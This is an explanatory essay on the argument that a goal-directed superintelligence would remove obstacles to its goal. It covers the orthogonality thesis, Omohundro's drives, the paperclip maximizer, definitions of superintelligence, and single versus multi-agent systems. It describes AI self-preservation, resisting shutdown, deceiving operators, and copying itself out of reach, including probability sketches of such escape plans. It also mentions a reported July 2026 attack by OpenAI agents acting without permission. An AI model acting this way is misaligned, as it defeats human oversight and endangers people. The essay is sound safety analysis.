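# Superintelligent AI and the argument that a goal-directed system would remove whatever blocks its goal

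## The argument in outline

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Nobody has built one, but mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked for more than sixty years how such a machine would behave. Several of them worry that a machine that is very good at reaching its goal has a reason to remove whatever would stop it, whatever the goal is in almost every case. Obstacles could include an off-switch, a rival machine, a law, or the people who built the machine. On this view, the danger depends more on the machine's goal than on how clever it is, and a harmless-sounding goal offers little protection.

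Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, has summarized the central idea with the example of a chess-playing robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play once someone turns it off, then it should try to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this and explained it to friends, while some people in his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed. The full argument has more steps, and a reader can accept this one and still reject several others.

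### Goals, means and expected utility

An agent chooses actions according to how well it expects them to bring about some result. A woman who has to travel to her sister's wedding is an agent in this sense. Being at the wedding is her final goal, which she pursues for its own sake. Buying a train ticket is an instrumental goal, because she wants the ticket only to help her get to the wedding.

Suppose she gives each way the day could go a number: 100 for arriving in time for the ceremony, 40 for arriving only for the party, and 0 for missing both. A utility function is a rule like this, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The train gives her an 80 per cent chance of seeing the ceremony and a 20 per cent chance of catching only the party. Its expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 100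 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. Driving through holiday traffic gives her even odds of the ceremony or the party alone, which comes to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, so she takes the train. An obstacle is anything that lowers an agent's chance of reaching its goal. If a tree falls across the line and one phone call would get it cleared, she has a reason to make the call.

Now suppose she asks a software assistant to book the cheapest ticket. It books a night coach that arrives after the party has ended. The assistant achieved its goal, which was different from hers. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it has or acts on goals that its developers or users did not intend.

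These terms apply regardless of what the agent is made of. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He added that he did not care what the goal was, or whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

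### The six steps

Authors divide the argument in different ways, but most versions contain the six claims below. The claims are of different kinds, which affects how they can be tested. An experiment cannot refute a claim about which minds are possible, and a proof cannot show what developers will build.

1. People can build a superintelligence. This is an empirical claim, a forecast about technology.
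2. A system's capability does not fix its goals. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. It is a conceptual claim about which agents are possible.
3. The system will pursue some goal, and its makers may fail to make it the goal they had in mind. This is an empirical claim about what developers build and what their training methods produce. Some defenders also lean on a mathematical result from economics, the expected utility theorem. They take it to show that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources for nothing, even by its own standards.
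4. Most final goals give the system a reason to secure itself and to remove obstacles. This is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals. Its core is conceptual, since it starts from what pursuing a goal involves. Researchers have since proved mathematical versions for simplified models. How strong the reason is for a particular system in a particular place is an empirical matter.
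5. The system will be able to act on that reason. This is an empirical claim about the strength of the machine compared with that of people, institutions and other machines.
6. People may be among the obstacles, because they can switch the system off, change its goals or build a competitor. This too is empirical, and it depends on the circumstances: what the goal is, and what people can still do to help or hinder it.

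If all six hold, the system has a motive and the means to take control away from people. The result could be a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future (disempowerment) or, in the worst case, extinction.

The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could understand the world far better than we do without being kind, but by itself it doesn't predict how a machine will act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) concluded from it only that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or humility. He thought it possible to build one that values human welfare, but just as possible, and probably technically easier, to build one that values only calculating the decimals of pi.

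The prediction comes from instrumental convergence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the argument's most outspoken defenders, compare it to driving in *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Drivers have different destinations, but almost all of them stop for fuel at some point, so an observer who doesn't know where they are going can still predict that most will stop at a petrol station. Yudkowsky and Soares stress the "almost" in "almost any goal", and grant that a smarter-than-human AI that cares deeply about people is not impossible. Bostrom adds that an observer can foresee that the system will pursue certain instrumental goals, but not what actions it will take to achieve them, because a superintelligence may find ways that occur to nobody else.

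The last step also limits how much good behaviour can reassure anyone. Bostrom imagines the pi-calculating machine cooperating with people when that gets it the most decimals. If the same machine expects to get more decimals by destroying the human species, its conduct changes at once, with no change in its goal. In a footnote, he adds that human beings might constitute threats to such a machine, and "certainly constitute physical resources".

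### How the argument took shape

The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler voiced the fear that machines might come to rule people, and Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later described how it could happen. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that learned from earlier games and could beat the person who had programmed them after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Such machines work faster than people can follow, so their owners may find out what has gone wrong only when it is too late. The owner of a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns war from a war game with badly chosen rules may win on points at the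 cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people who cannot step in once a machine has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener pointed out that the goal people specify can differ from the goal they mean, and that a machine may act too fast for them to stop it. Nothing in his examples resists being stopped, however. The enchanted broom in the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which he also cites, nearly drowns the boy because the boy cannot stop it in time.

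The British statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway growth in capability. In the IBM research lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines. He said it might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965) set out the reasoning more fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to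 keep it under control". He did not explain why it might not be docile.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook credits Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, with a thought experiment about an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Because more computing power would help, the AI takes over all the resources of the Earth to build supercomputers. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, lists Minsky only as a possible source of the idea. The example shows how even an abstract goal, such as a mathematical proof, can lead a system to seek matter and energy.

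The best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, which Bostrom described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) as a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In his example, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to alter its goal. According to the entry *Paperclip Maximizer* on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of this debate, paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal carries little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. Bostrom also wrote that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could kill other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour, or block their attempts to interfere.

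At that stage, Good and Bostrom both still favored building superintelligence early. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom judged that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimize the overall risk, since it could protect people from other dangers such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology.

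Omohundro (2008) turned the scattered examples into a general claim about machines that pursue goals. He argued that a chess-playing robot, unless its designers take special precautions, will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody has to program these tendencies in, because they follow from the goal of winning at chess. In the lecture of the same year he applied the point to safeguards, saying that if getting past a barrier serves the system's goals, the system "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". He later extended the chess example to a case where the obstacle is a person. In a passage that Hot Air quoted in *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), he argued that a robot that expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently.

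Bostrom's 2012 paper named and defined two ideas that earlier writers had not kept separate: that an agent's goals are independent of its intelligence, and that agents with different goals tend to adopt the same means. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both ideas to a wide readership and connected them to the possibility that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead over everyone else. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave what became a standard household example. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off, so the task alone gives it a reason to keep itself running. The robot has this reason even though its task takes only a few minutes, unlike the paperclip machine's goal, which has no limit.

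Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), recast the argument for systems that developers train instead of programming by hand. In their version, the danger comes from training, which leaves the system with many strange preferences that nobody chose and that researchers cannot easily predict, rather than from a programmer entering the wrong goal. The book's supplement adds that people who have built one superintelligence can build another, and the second might destroy the first or force it to share the universe's resources. The first system therefore has a reason to stop people before they succeed in building a competitor.

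### Why the machine needs no malice

The argument requires a system that has some way to predict the effects of its actions and some rule for ranking them. The system does not have to fear being shut down or hate the people who might do it, though words such as "want" and "resist" can suggest such feelings. A chess program keeps its queen when it has compared lines of play and found that those in which it keeps the queen score better. A system that could foresee its own shutdown could compare plans in the same way, and would rank those that keep it running above those that end with the goal unfinished.

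Bostrom points out that an agent may not value its survival for its own sake and still protect itself, in a fairly wide range of conditions, as a means to something else. For that reason he was uneasy with Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower might hold in check. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but we would not say they have a drive to do it.

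The argument also doesn't require the system to be conscious. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote of the inner life of an artificial intellect with the proviso "if it has one", and his reasoning about paperclips doesn't depend on whether it does. A machine may also lack a human's resentment of servitude. Bostrom acknowledged that people are rarely willing slaves, but he found nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and which has no wish to revolt or free itself.

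Yudkowsky and Soares sum up the threat as indifference. The superintelligence they describe has a very large number of odd preferences, none of which is best satisfied by happy, free, living people, but it has no passionate wish to see humanity gone. It is in roughly the same position as the wedding guest, who has the tree cleared from the railway line because she has a train to catch, not because she dislikes trees.

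## What a superintelligent system would be, and whether it must be one system

The first step of the argument, that people can build a superintelligence, depends on what would count as one. Good and Bostrom both defined it by comparing a machine with people. Other researchers have tried to measure intelligence without that comparison, or have broken it into separate abilities and scored each one. The choice of definition matters because a machine with one serious weakness can meet some of these definitions and fail others, while taking control away from people would require several skills at once.

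### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so a machine that outclassed every physicist, general and novelist would still fall short if a good poker player could beat it at poker. His prediction of runaway growth required only skill at designing machines, which a system could have while lacking many other skills. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call such a system recursive AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the range of a human mind.) They define recursive AI as an AI that can carry out the whole cycle of AI research without people and produce markedly more advanced systems. They think it could lead to superintelligence, but they define the two separately.

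In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also compared the machine with people, but in different terms. His definition requires a system that "greatly exceeds" human performance in "virtually all" domains, so it can have some gaps, but being only slightly better than people is not enough. A chess program doesn't qualify, however easily it beats the world champion, because chess is a single domain. Bostrom put no number on either phrase, so two people could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent. His definition also doesn't require the machine to be an agent.

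Bostrom described three forms a superintelligent system could take. A speed superintelligence does whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of thinking in one working day. Its speed would help less when it had to wait for an experiment or a delivery. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of anything that exists now. Companies and scientific communities are weak versions of it, and they do best on problems they can split into parts and work on separately. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and much better, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees, which would not develop calculus even with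 more time and greater numbers.

Bostrom thought that any of these forms could eventually build the other two, so which comes first makes little difference in the long run. The form matters more to the argument about obstacles, because a collective may have no single goal to obstruct.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. In words, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula turns this into a single number:

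Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap it at 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that simulates the environment. Simple environments have short programs.
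- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- Σ adds the results over every environment that a computer could simulate within the cap, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

The weights can change which system counts as more intelligent. Suppose only three environments exist, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 6 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. A specialist that collects the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.25. A generalist that collects half the reward in every environment scores 0.5 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/64), or about 0.20, so the specialist counts as more intelligent. If all three environments counted equally, the generalist would score higher, with an average of 0.5 against 0.33.

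Legg and Hutter defend the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects the razor as a reason for the formula. The criticism matters because no choice of weights is neutral, since even the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language.

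The formula is also hard to use in practice. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only asymptotically computable. A computer can get closer and closer to the true score but cannot, in general, tell how close it is. The formula ranks agents but does not specify a score at which superintelligence begins. Its main use in the argument is to define exactly one idea of intelligence, which is how well an agent gets whatever an environment rewards.

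### Percentiles and ability profiles

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to comparing machines with people, but added numbers. They placed systems on a grid by performance and by breadth, which is either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes the general column: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, the Go program, counts as a Virtuoso in the narrow column.

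A system that is both Superhuman and general would be a superintelligence on this grid. This standard is looser than Good's, since it covers most tasks, not all, and looser than Bostrom's, since a system could beat every human by a small margin and still qualify. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two degrees of breadth and propose five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Their objection is a strong one for present systems, since a program that writes essays, software and legal letters but cannot remember yesterday's conversation fits neither "narrow" nor "general" well.

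Hendrycks and many co-authors, including Omohundro, examine that unevenness directly. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To test for it, they adapt human tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10 points. The table shows the scores they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

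| Ability | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
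| Working memory | Putting a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address someone gave earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a drawn maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Hearing whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
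| Speed | Quickly picking the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Many of the tests it failed are easy for people, though Hendrycks and colleagues judged AI systems far smarter than well-educated adults on some specific tasks. They acknowledge that their examples are in English, that the equal weights are one choice among many, and that the tests leave out physical skills. The scale stops well short of superintelligence, since a score of 100 means only that the system has mastered what a highly proficient, well-educated person can do.

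### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

These scores are a year old, and developers have since released newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so 57 is not a reliable guide to the present level. Hendrycks and colleagues saw the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as rapid progress, but in October 2025 they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year, because a system would first have to overcome several hard problems, such as learning continually and not making things up.

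Morris and colleagues' grid is even harder to apply to current systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that the systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent. Rating a newer system higher would require data on how skilled adults perform on the same broad set of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from May that builds on the grid, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. A model with a record score on a difficult mathematics test may therefore be far ahead of most people in mathematics while its level on the grid remains unknown.

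The systems of late 2026 are easier to rate on each ability separately than on one overall scale. They can surpass nearly everyone in some fields, while a weakness in another may persist or may disappear with the next model. These measurements of the systems don't show that any of them greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. They also can't show that such a system is far off, because a total score is a poor guide to how soon a developer will fix a particular weakness.

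A system may also become dangerous before it is superintelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. They include an AI that can design and carry out multi-stage cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and "self-sustaining AI", which could operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. Self-sustaining AI comes closest to the machine in Omohundro's argument, and its definition doesn't require ability in unrelated subjects such as history or music.

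### The word in American politics

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to put controls on their models, to have internal teams and outside auditors check those controls, and to have a board committee provide oversight. Neither the long passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* nor the summary by an American law firm, Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), defines "super intelligence". The commitments cover "frontier models", and the signatories want every company that trains and deploys them to adopt the same controls.

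Trump signed an executive order on the same day that does define the term. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their official communications. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition, which covers whatever an existing statute already calls artificial intelligence. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives, which would include an email filter. Trump explained the choice by saying that "the word super is the best word of all". The order also calls for draft legislation with a new definition. Arnold & Porter put the deadline in late November 2026 and point out that only Congress can change the statute.

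A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar uses "superintelligence" in a sense much closer to what philosophers have in mind. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This bar is lower than Bostrom's, because a system only has to match humans, and only across a broad range. A system that Hendrycks and colleagues would call AGI would probably meet it. The bill would also cover any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. That criterion may be sensible in a law, because it targets the harm itself, but in an argument it would beg the question by making it true by definition that a superintelligence could disempower us.

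### Why the skills have to come together

Suppose a system expects its operators to switch it off, and plans to keep a copy of itself running elsewhere. It has to work out when the shutdown will come, break into a suitable computer, find money to keep that computer running, and give its operators no reason to look. If it succeeds at each of these nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole plan works with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. If it manages to find the money only one time in ten, the probability falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7 per cent, even though its average success rate across the four tasks has dropped only from 0.9 to 0.7.

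In the same calculation, making one of the strong skills perfect raises the chance of success only from about 7 to about 8 per cent, while raising the weak skill to 0.9 instead increases it ninefold. A system with uneven abilities can therefore look harmless for a long time and then become capable of such a plan after a single improvement, which its developers may have made for ordinary reasons.

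Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point by comparing a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its worst parts. They add their ten scores together but warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. Multiplying the scores would give a single weakness too much weight. GPT-5 would score zero, yet it could do plenty of useful work, because most tasks don't need all ten abilities. For the argument, the skill that matters is the weakest one a particular plan requires.

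Real plans can also be more or less likely to succeed than the calculation implies. A step that works one time in ten has about an 88 per cent chance of working at least once in twenty independent tries, so repeated tries can make up for a lack of skill. This holds only where a failed try has minor consequences and alerts nobody. A system that tries to deceive its operators and fails may not get a second chance. Long plans can easily fail even when the system has no weak skill. If each of twenty independent steps succeeds nine times in ten, all twenty succeed only about 12 per cent of the time.

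A system can also work around abilities it lacks, using what Hendrycks and colleagues call capability contortions. For example, engineers give a model that cannot form lasting memories a very long text to read before each task, or attach a search engine to a model that gets facts wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these workarounds brittle, and think that long texts won't be enough for work that builds on days or weeks of experience. A more radical workaround is to get the missing skill from someone else, possibly another machine.

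### One agent or many services

The discussion so far has assumed one system with one plan. Drexler challenged that assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that studies of superintelligence had usually treated AI as a rational, utility-directed agent, and that this picture began as an idealized model of human decision makers. AI engineers instead build separate systems for tasks such as translating, designing circuits and checking proofs. Drexler's alternative, which he called comprehensive AI services, is a growing collection of such systems that could together do any job, including developing new services. The collection would be superintelligent in its range and would keep improving, but no part of it would pursue a goal for the whole.

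In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. He avoided the term AGI because people who use it tend to mean an AGI agent. His model includes agents as useful products of the system, not as its centre. He revisited the model after large language models arrived, in the Alignment Forum essay *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, where he described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

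If Drexler is right, the argument is much weaker at its third step, where the system pursues some goal. Unlike Russell's coffee robot, a translation service chooses only words, not actions in the wider world, so its own shutdown is not among the outcomes it compares. The services could still do great harm together, as markets and bureaucracies sometimes do, without any of them having a motive to remove people.

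The best-known case for expecting agents anyway is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, which was online by 2017, before Drexler's report. Branwen argued against the proposal to build only "tool AIs", which supply information while people approve and carry out every action. He argued that agents would be worth more than tools, because a person who has to approve each step is slow and expensive. Agents would also be more intelligent, because they can choose what data to learn from, which calculations are worth running and how to adjust their own design. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches this kind of skill, choosing actions to achieve a result. A company that kept its AI as a tool would then lose to one that used an agent.

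Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) that developers won't get a docile tool just by wanting one, since training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. They add that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. The claim about customers needs little defence, but the claim about training is more contentious, and it matters to researchers who hope to build very capable systems that do not act as agents.

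Gwern's argument is stronger against tool AI than against Drexler's network of services, which can run without a person approving each step and which Drexler expects to contain agents. Even if Gwern is right about the commercial value of agents, most of the intelligence could still sit in large models that learn by prediction from fixed data, with agents calling on them as needed. The main disagreement is over whether an agent that controls its own learning gains a lasting lead. If it does, one agent may end up directing the services; otherwise, specialization could persist even in a world full of agents.

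*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025), a more recent paper from Google DeepMind, argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of separate agents with complementary skills and different kinds of access, none of them generally intelligent alone. The paper describes two ways such agents could achieve more together than any one of them could. They might form a group with its own purpose, as people do when they set up a corporation. Or they might trade, as people do in financial markets, where prices combine what many participants know and no participant has to understand the whole.

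A patchwork of agents could carry out a plan that each would probably fail at alone, as the arithmetic of the four skills shows. The system that was bad with money had a 7 per cent chance of carrying out its plan. If it can pass that step to an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten, the chance rises to 66 per cent. Handovers can also fail, because agents misunderstand one another and may have different goals. If the plan now needs three handovers, and each goes right 95 per cent of the time, the chance is about 56 per cent, still about eight times what the system could manage alone. A developer who tests each agent by itself would find none capable of the plan, so Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards on the interactions between agents as well as on the agents.

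The argument applies nearly unchanged to a corporation of AI agents, because a corporation can have a goal that no employee holds privately and can remove obstacles to it, for instance by lobbying against a law or buying a rival. A market has no goal. It may still push people aside because they cost more than machines, but no participant will hide this from them or plan against their attempts to stop it without a reason to do so. A group of AI agents may also start to act together without their makers' permission, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

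### A group of copies with a shared goal

A developer can run many copies of the same model at once, so a group of AI agents may consist of copies with the same final goal. Most of the argument still applies to such a group, but each copy has little reason to protect itself as long as others keep pursuing the goal. A paperclip maximizer's goal, for example, is for paperclips to exist, whichever machine makes them. One copy might let its operators switch it off, or even help them, if that kept their attention away from the others. An experimenter who sees one copy accept shutdown therefore learns little about how the group would respond to a threat to all its members.

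Copies of the same program do not necessarily pursue the same outcome. Suppose that Russell's robot has the goal "I bring the coffee". Only one of two copies can bring it, so each has a reason to get the other out of the way. If the goal is "the coffee arrives", they have a reason to cooperate. Copies pursue the same outcome only when their goal describes a state of the world without mentioning the agent that pursues it.

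An off-switch also works less well against a group. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raises the case of an agent whose copies on other machines may keep running after the operators shut down the original. If there are ten copies, and the operators have an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and stopping each one, at least one copy survives about 65 per cent of the time. Assuming independence overstates the copies' chance of survival, however. If all ten run in one company's data centre, a single decision can stop them together, so the number of separate places where they run matters more than the number of copies.

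Copies also have the same gaps. If a model handles money badly, ten copies of it are likely to make the same mistake. In Bostrom's terms, copying adds to collective superintelligence, and perhaps to speed, but does little for quality. A group of different systems can fill such gaps more easily, but its members may have different goals, and people can use those differences, for example by rewarding one system for reporting on another. Copies that aim for the same state of the world have nothing to bargain over, though they may disagree about how to bring it about because each has different information. They need to communicate to settle such disagreements, so a limit on communication would be an obstacle to the group, though it would hardly affect a copy working alone.

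## Why high intelligence does not settle what a system wants

Legg and Hutter's formula measures how much reward an agent collects, whatever the reward is for, and none of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test is the ability to want the right things. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine can be very intelligent without having sensible aims. It could outthink every physicist and still be willing to destroy a planet to make paperclips, though many people expect that a machine that intelligent would recognize that paperclips aren't worth it.

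Bostrom wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, like those of a graph, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. If the horizontal axis is intelligence and each height is a different final goal, nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. One point far to the right stands for a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

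Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is working out what actions would bring about a given result. It does not include deciding which results are worth having. An officer who can get a thousand tonnes of cement across a war zone on time is intelligent in this sense whether the cement is for a hospital or a bunker. Bostrom chose this narrow definition because he wanted to predict what different systems would do, and a system that plans well can change the world a great deal whether or not a philosopher would call it reasonable. The definition also makes the thesis easier to defend because it doesn't count good aims as part of intelligence.

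Nick Bostrom suspects that people are misled by having met only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. This explains why our expectations may be unreliable, but it doesn't yet show that they are wrong.

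### Hume, Parfit and the exceptions

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that a belief alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, this answers the objection that an intelligent machine would learn that some acts are wrong and change what it wants as a result. The machine could learn every moral truth and still pursue its original goal, such as calculating the digits of pi.

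Many philosophers think Hume was wrong, so Bostrom doesn't rely on him. Suppose that the belief "it is wrong to take this hospital's electricity" can motivate by itself. Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could still hold:

- The machine has the belief and it has some pull, but its standing desire for more digits is stronger.
- The machine never acquires the belief, because high intelligence in the narrow sense doesn't guarantee beliefs of the motivating kind.
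- The machine is so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires, and its builders can direct it at any goal they like.

Each is only a possibility, but the thesis is itself a claim about what is possible, so one of them is enough.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, which many philosophers take to include having reasonable aims. He uses an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man cares normally about his future pains and pleasures unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he suffers and minds it like anyone else, but he ignores that suffering when he plans. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be an excellent planner either way. For example, he could find the best surgeon in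 the country, negotiate a lower fee and book an operation without anaesthetic for a Tuesday.

The words "more or less" in the thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also excludes every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence and every goal too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time. None of these exceptions supports the hope that intelligence will bring kindness, since counting sand is a simple goal that doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

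### What a denial would commit someone to

Armstrong's main argument is that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for some goal G, no efficient agent pursuing G can exist in the real world. If that were true, a being with unlimited time and intelligence that wanted G would fail if it tried to design such an agent, and so would a human society with a million years and huge resources. Neither training by reward nor evolutionary pressure could produce the agent. Even a rich society that badly wanted G could not achieve it by its own efforts, because a society can itself count as an efficient agent.

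Armstrong thinks this last consequence conflicts with everything we know about human nature, and for paperclips that is hard to dispute. If making paperclips became the only way to avert a war, people would get very good at it. A critic could answer that those people would want peace, and paperclips only as a means, so the example isn't evidence about final goals. Armstrong replies that a person with a gun to his head will pursue almost any instrumental goal with care and skill, and the gun doesn't change how clever he is. Engineers could combine the roles of gunman and victim in one machine that, seen from outside, pursues G. A simple part would check whether G is advancing and punish the rest if it isn't, while a capable part would want above all to avoid punishment.

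One argument that high intelligence does not settle a system's goals uses an "Oracle", a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If an AI of ordinary human ability with goal G is connected to the Oracle, it can ask about each of its options and pick the one that best serves G. Together, the two systems form a superintelligent agent with that goal. This works only if the Oracle answers truthfully whatever the questioner intends. Someone who believes that intelligence brings morality could reply that the Oracle would refuse to help with a bad goal, but they would then have to hold that nobody can build an excellent forecaster without also giving it a conscience.

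Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for machines we could build but do not prove it. He thinks it very unlikely that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a few goals, partly because designers who foresaw this would work to prevent it. He finds it more plausible that we would be unable to build superintelligences with some kinds of goal.

### Possible, easy and likely

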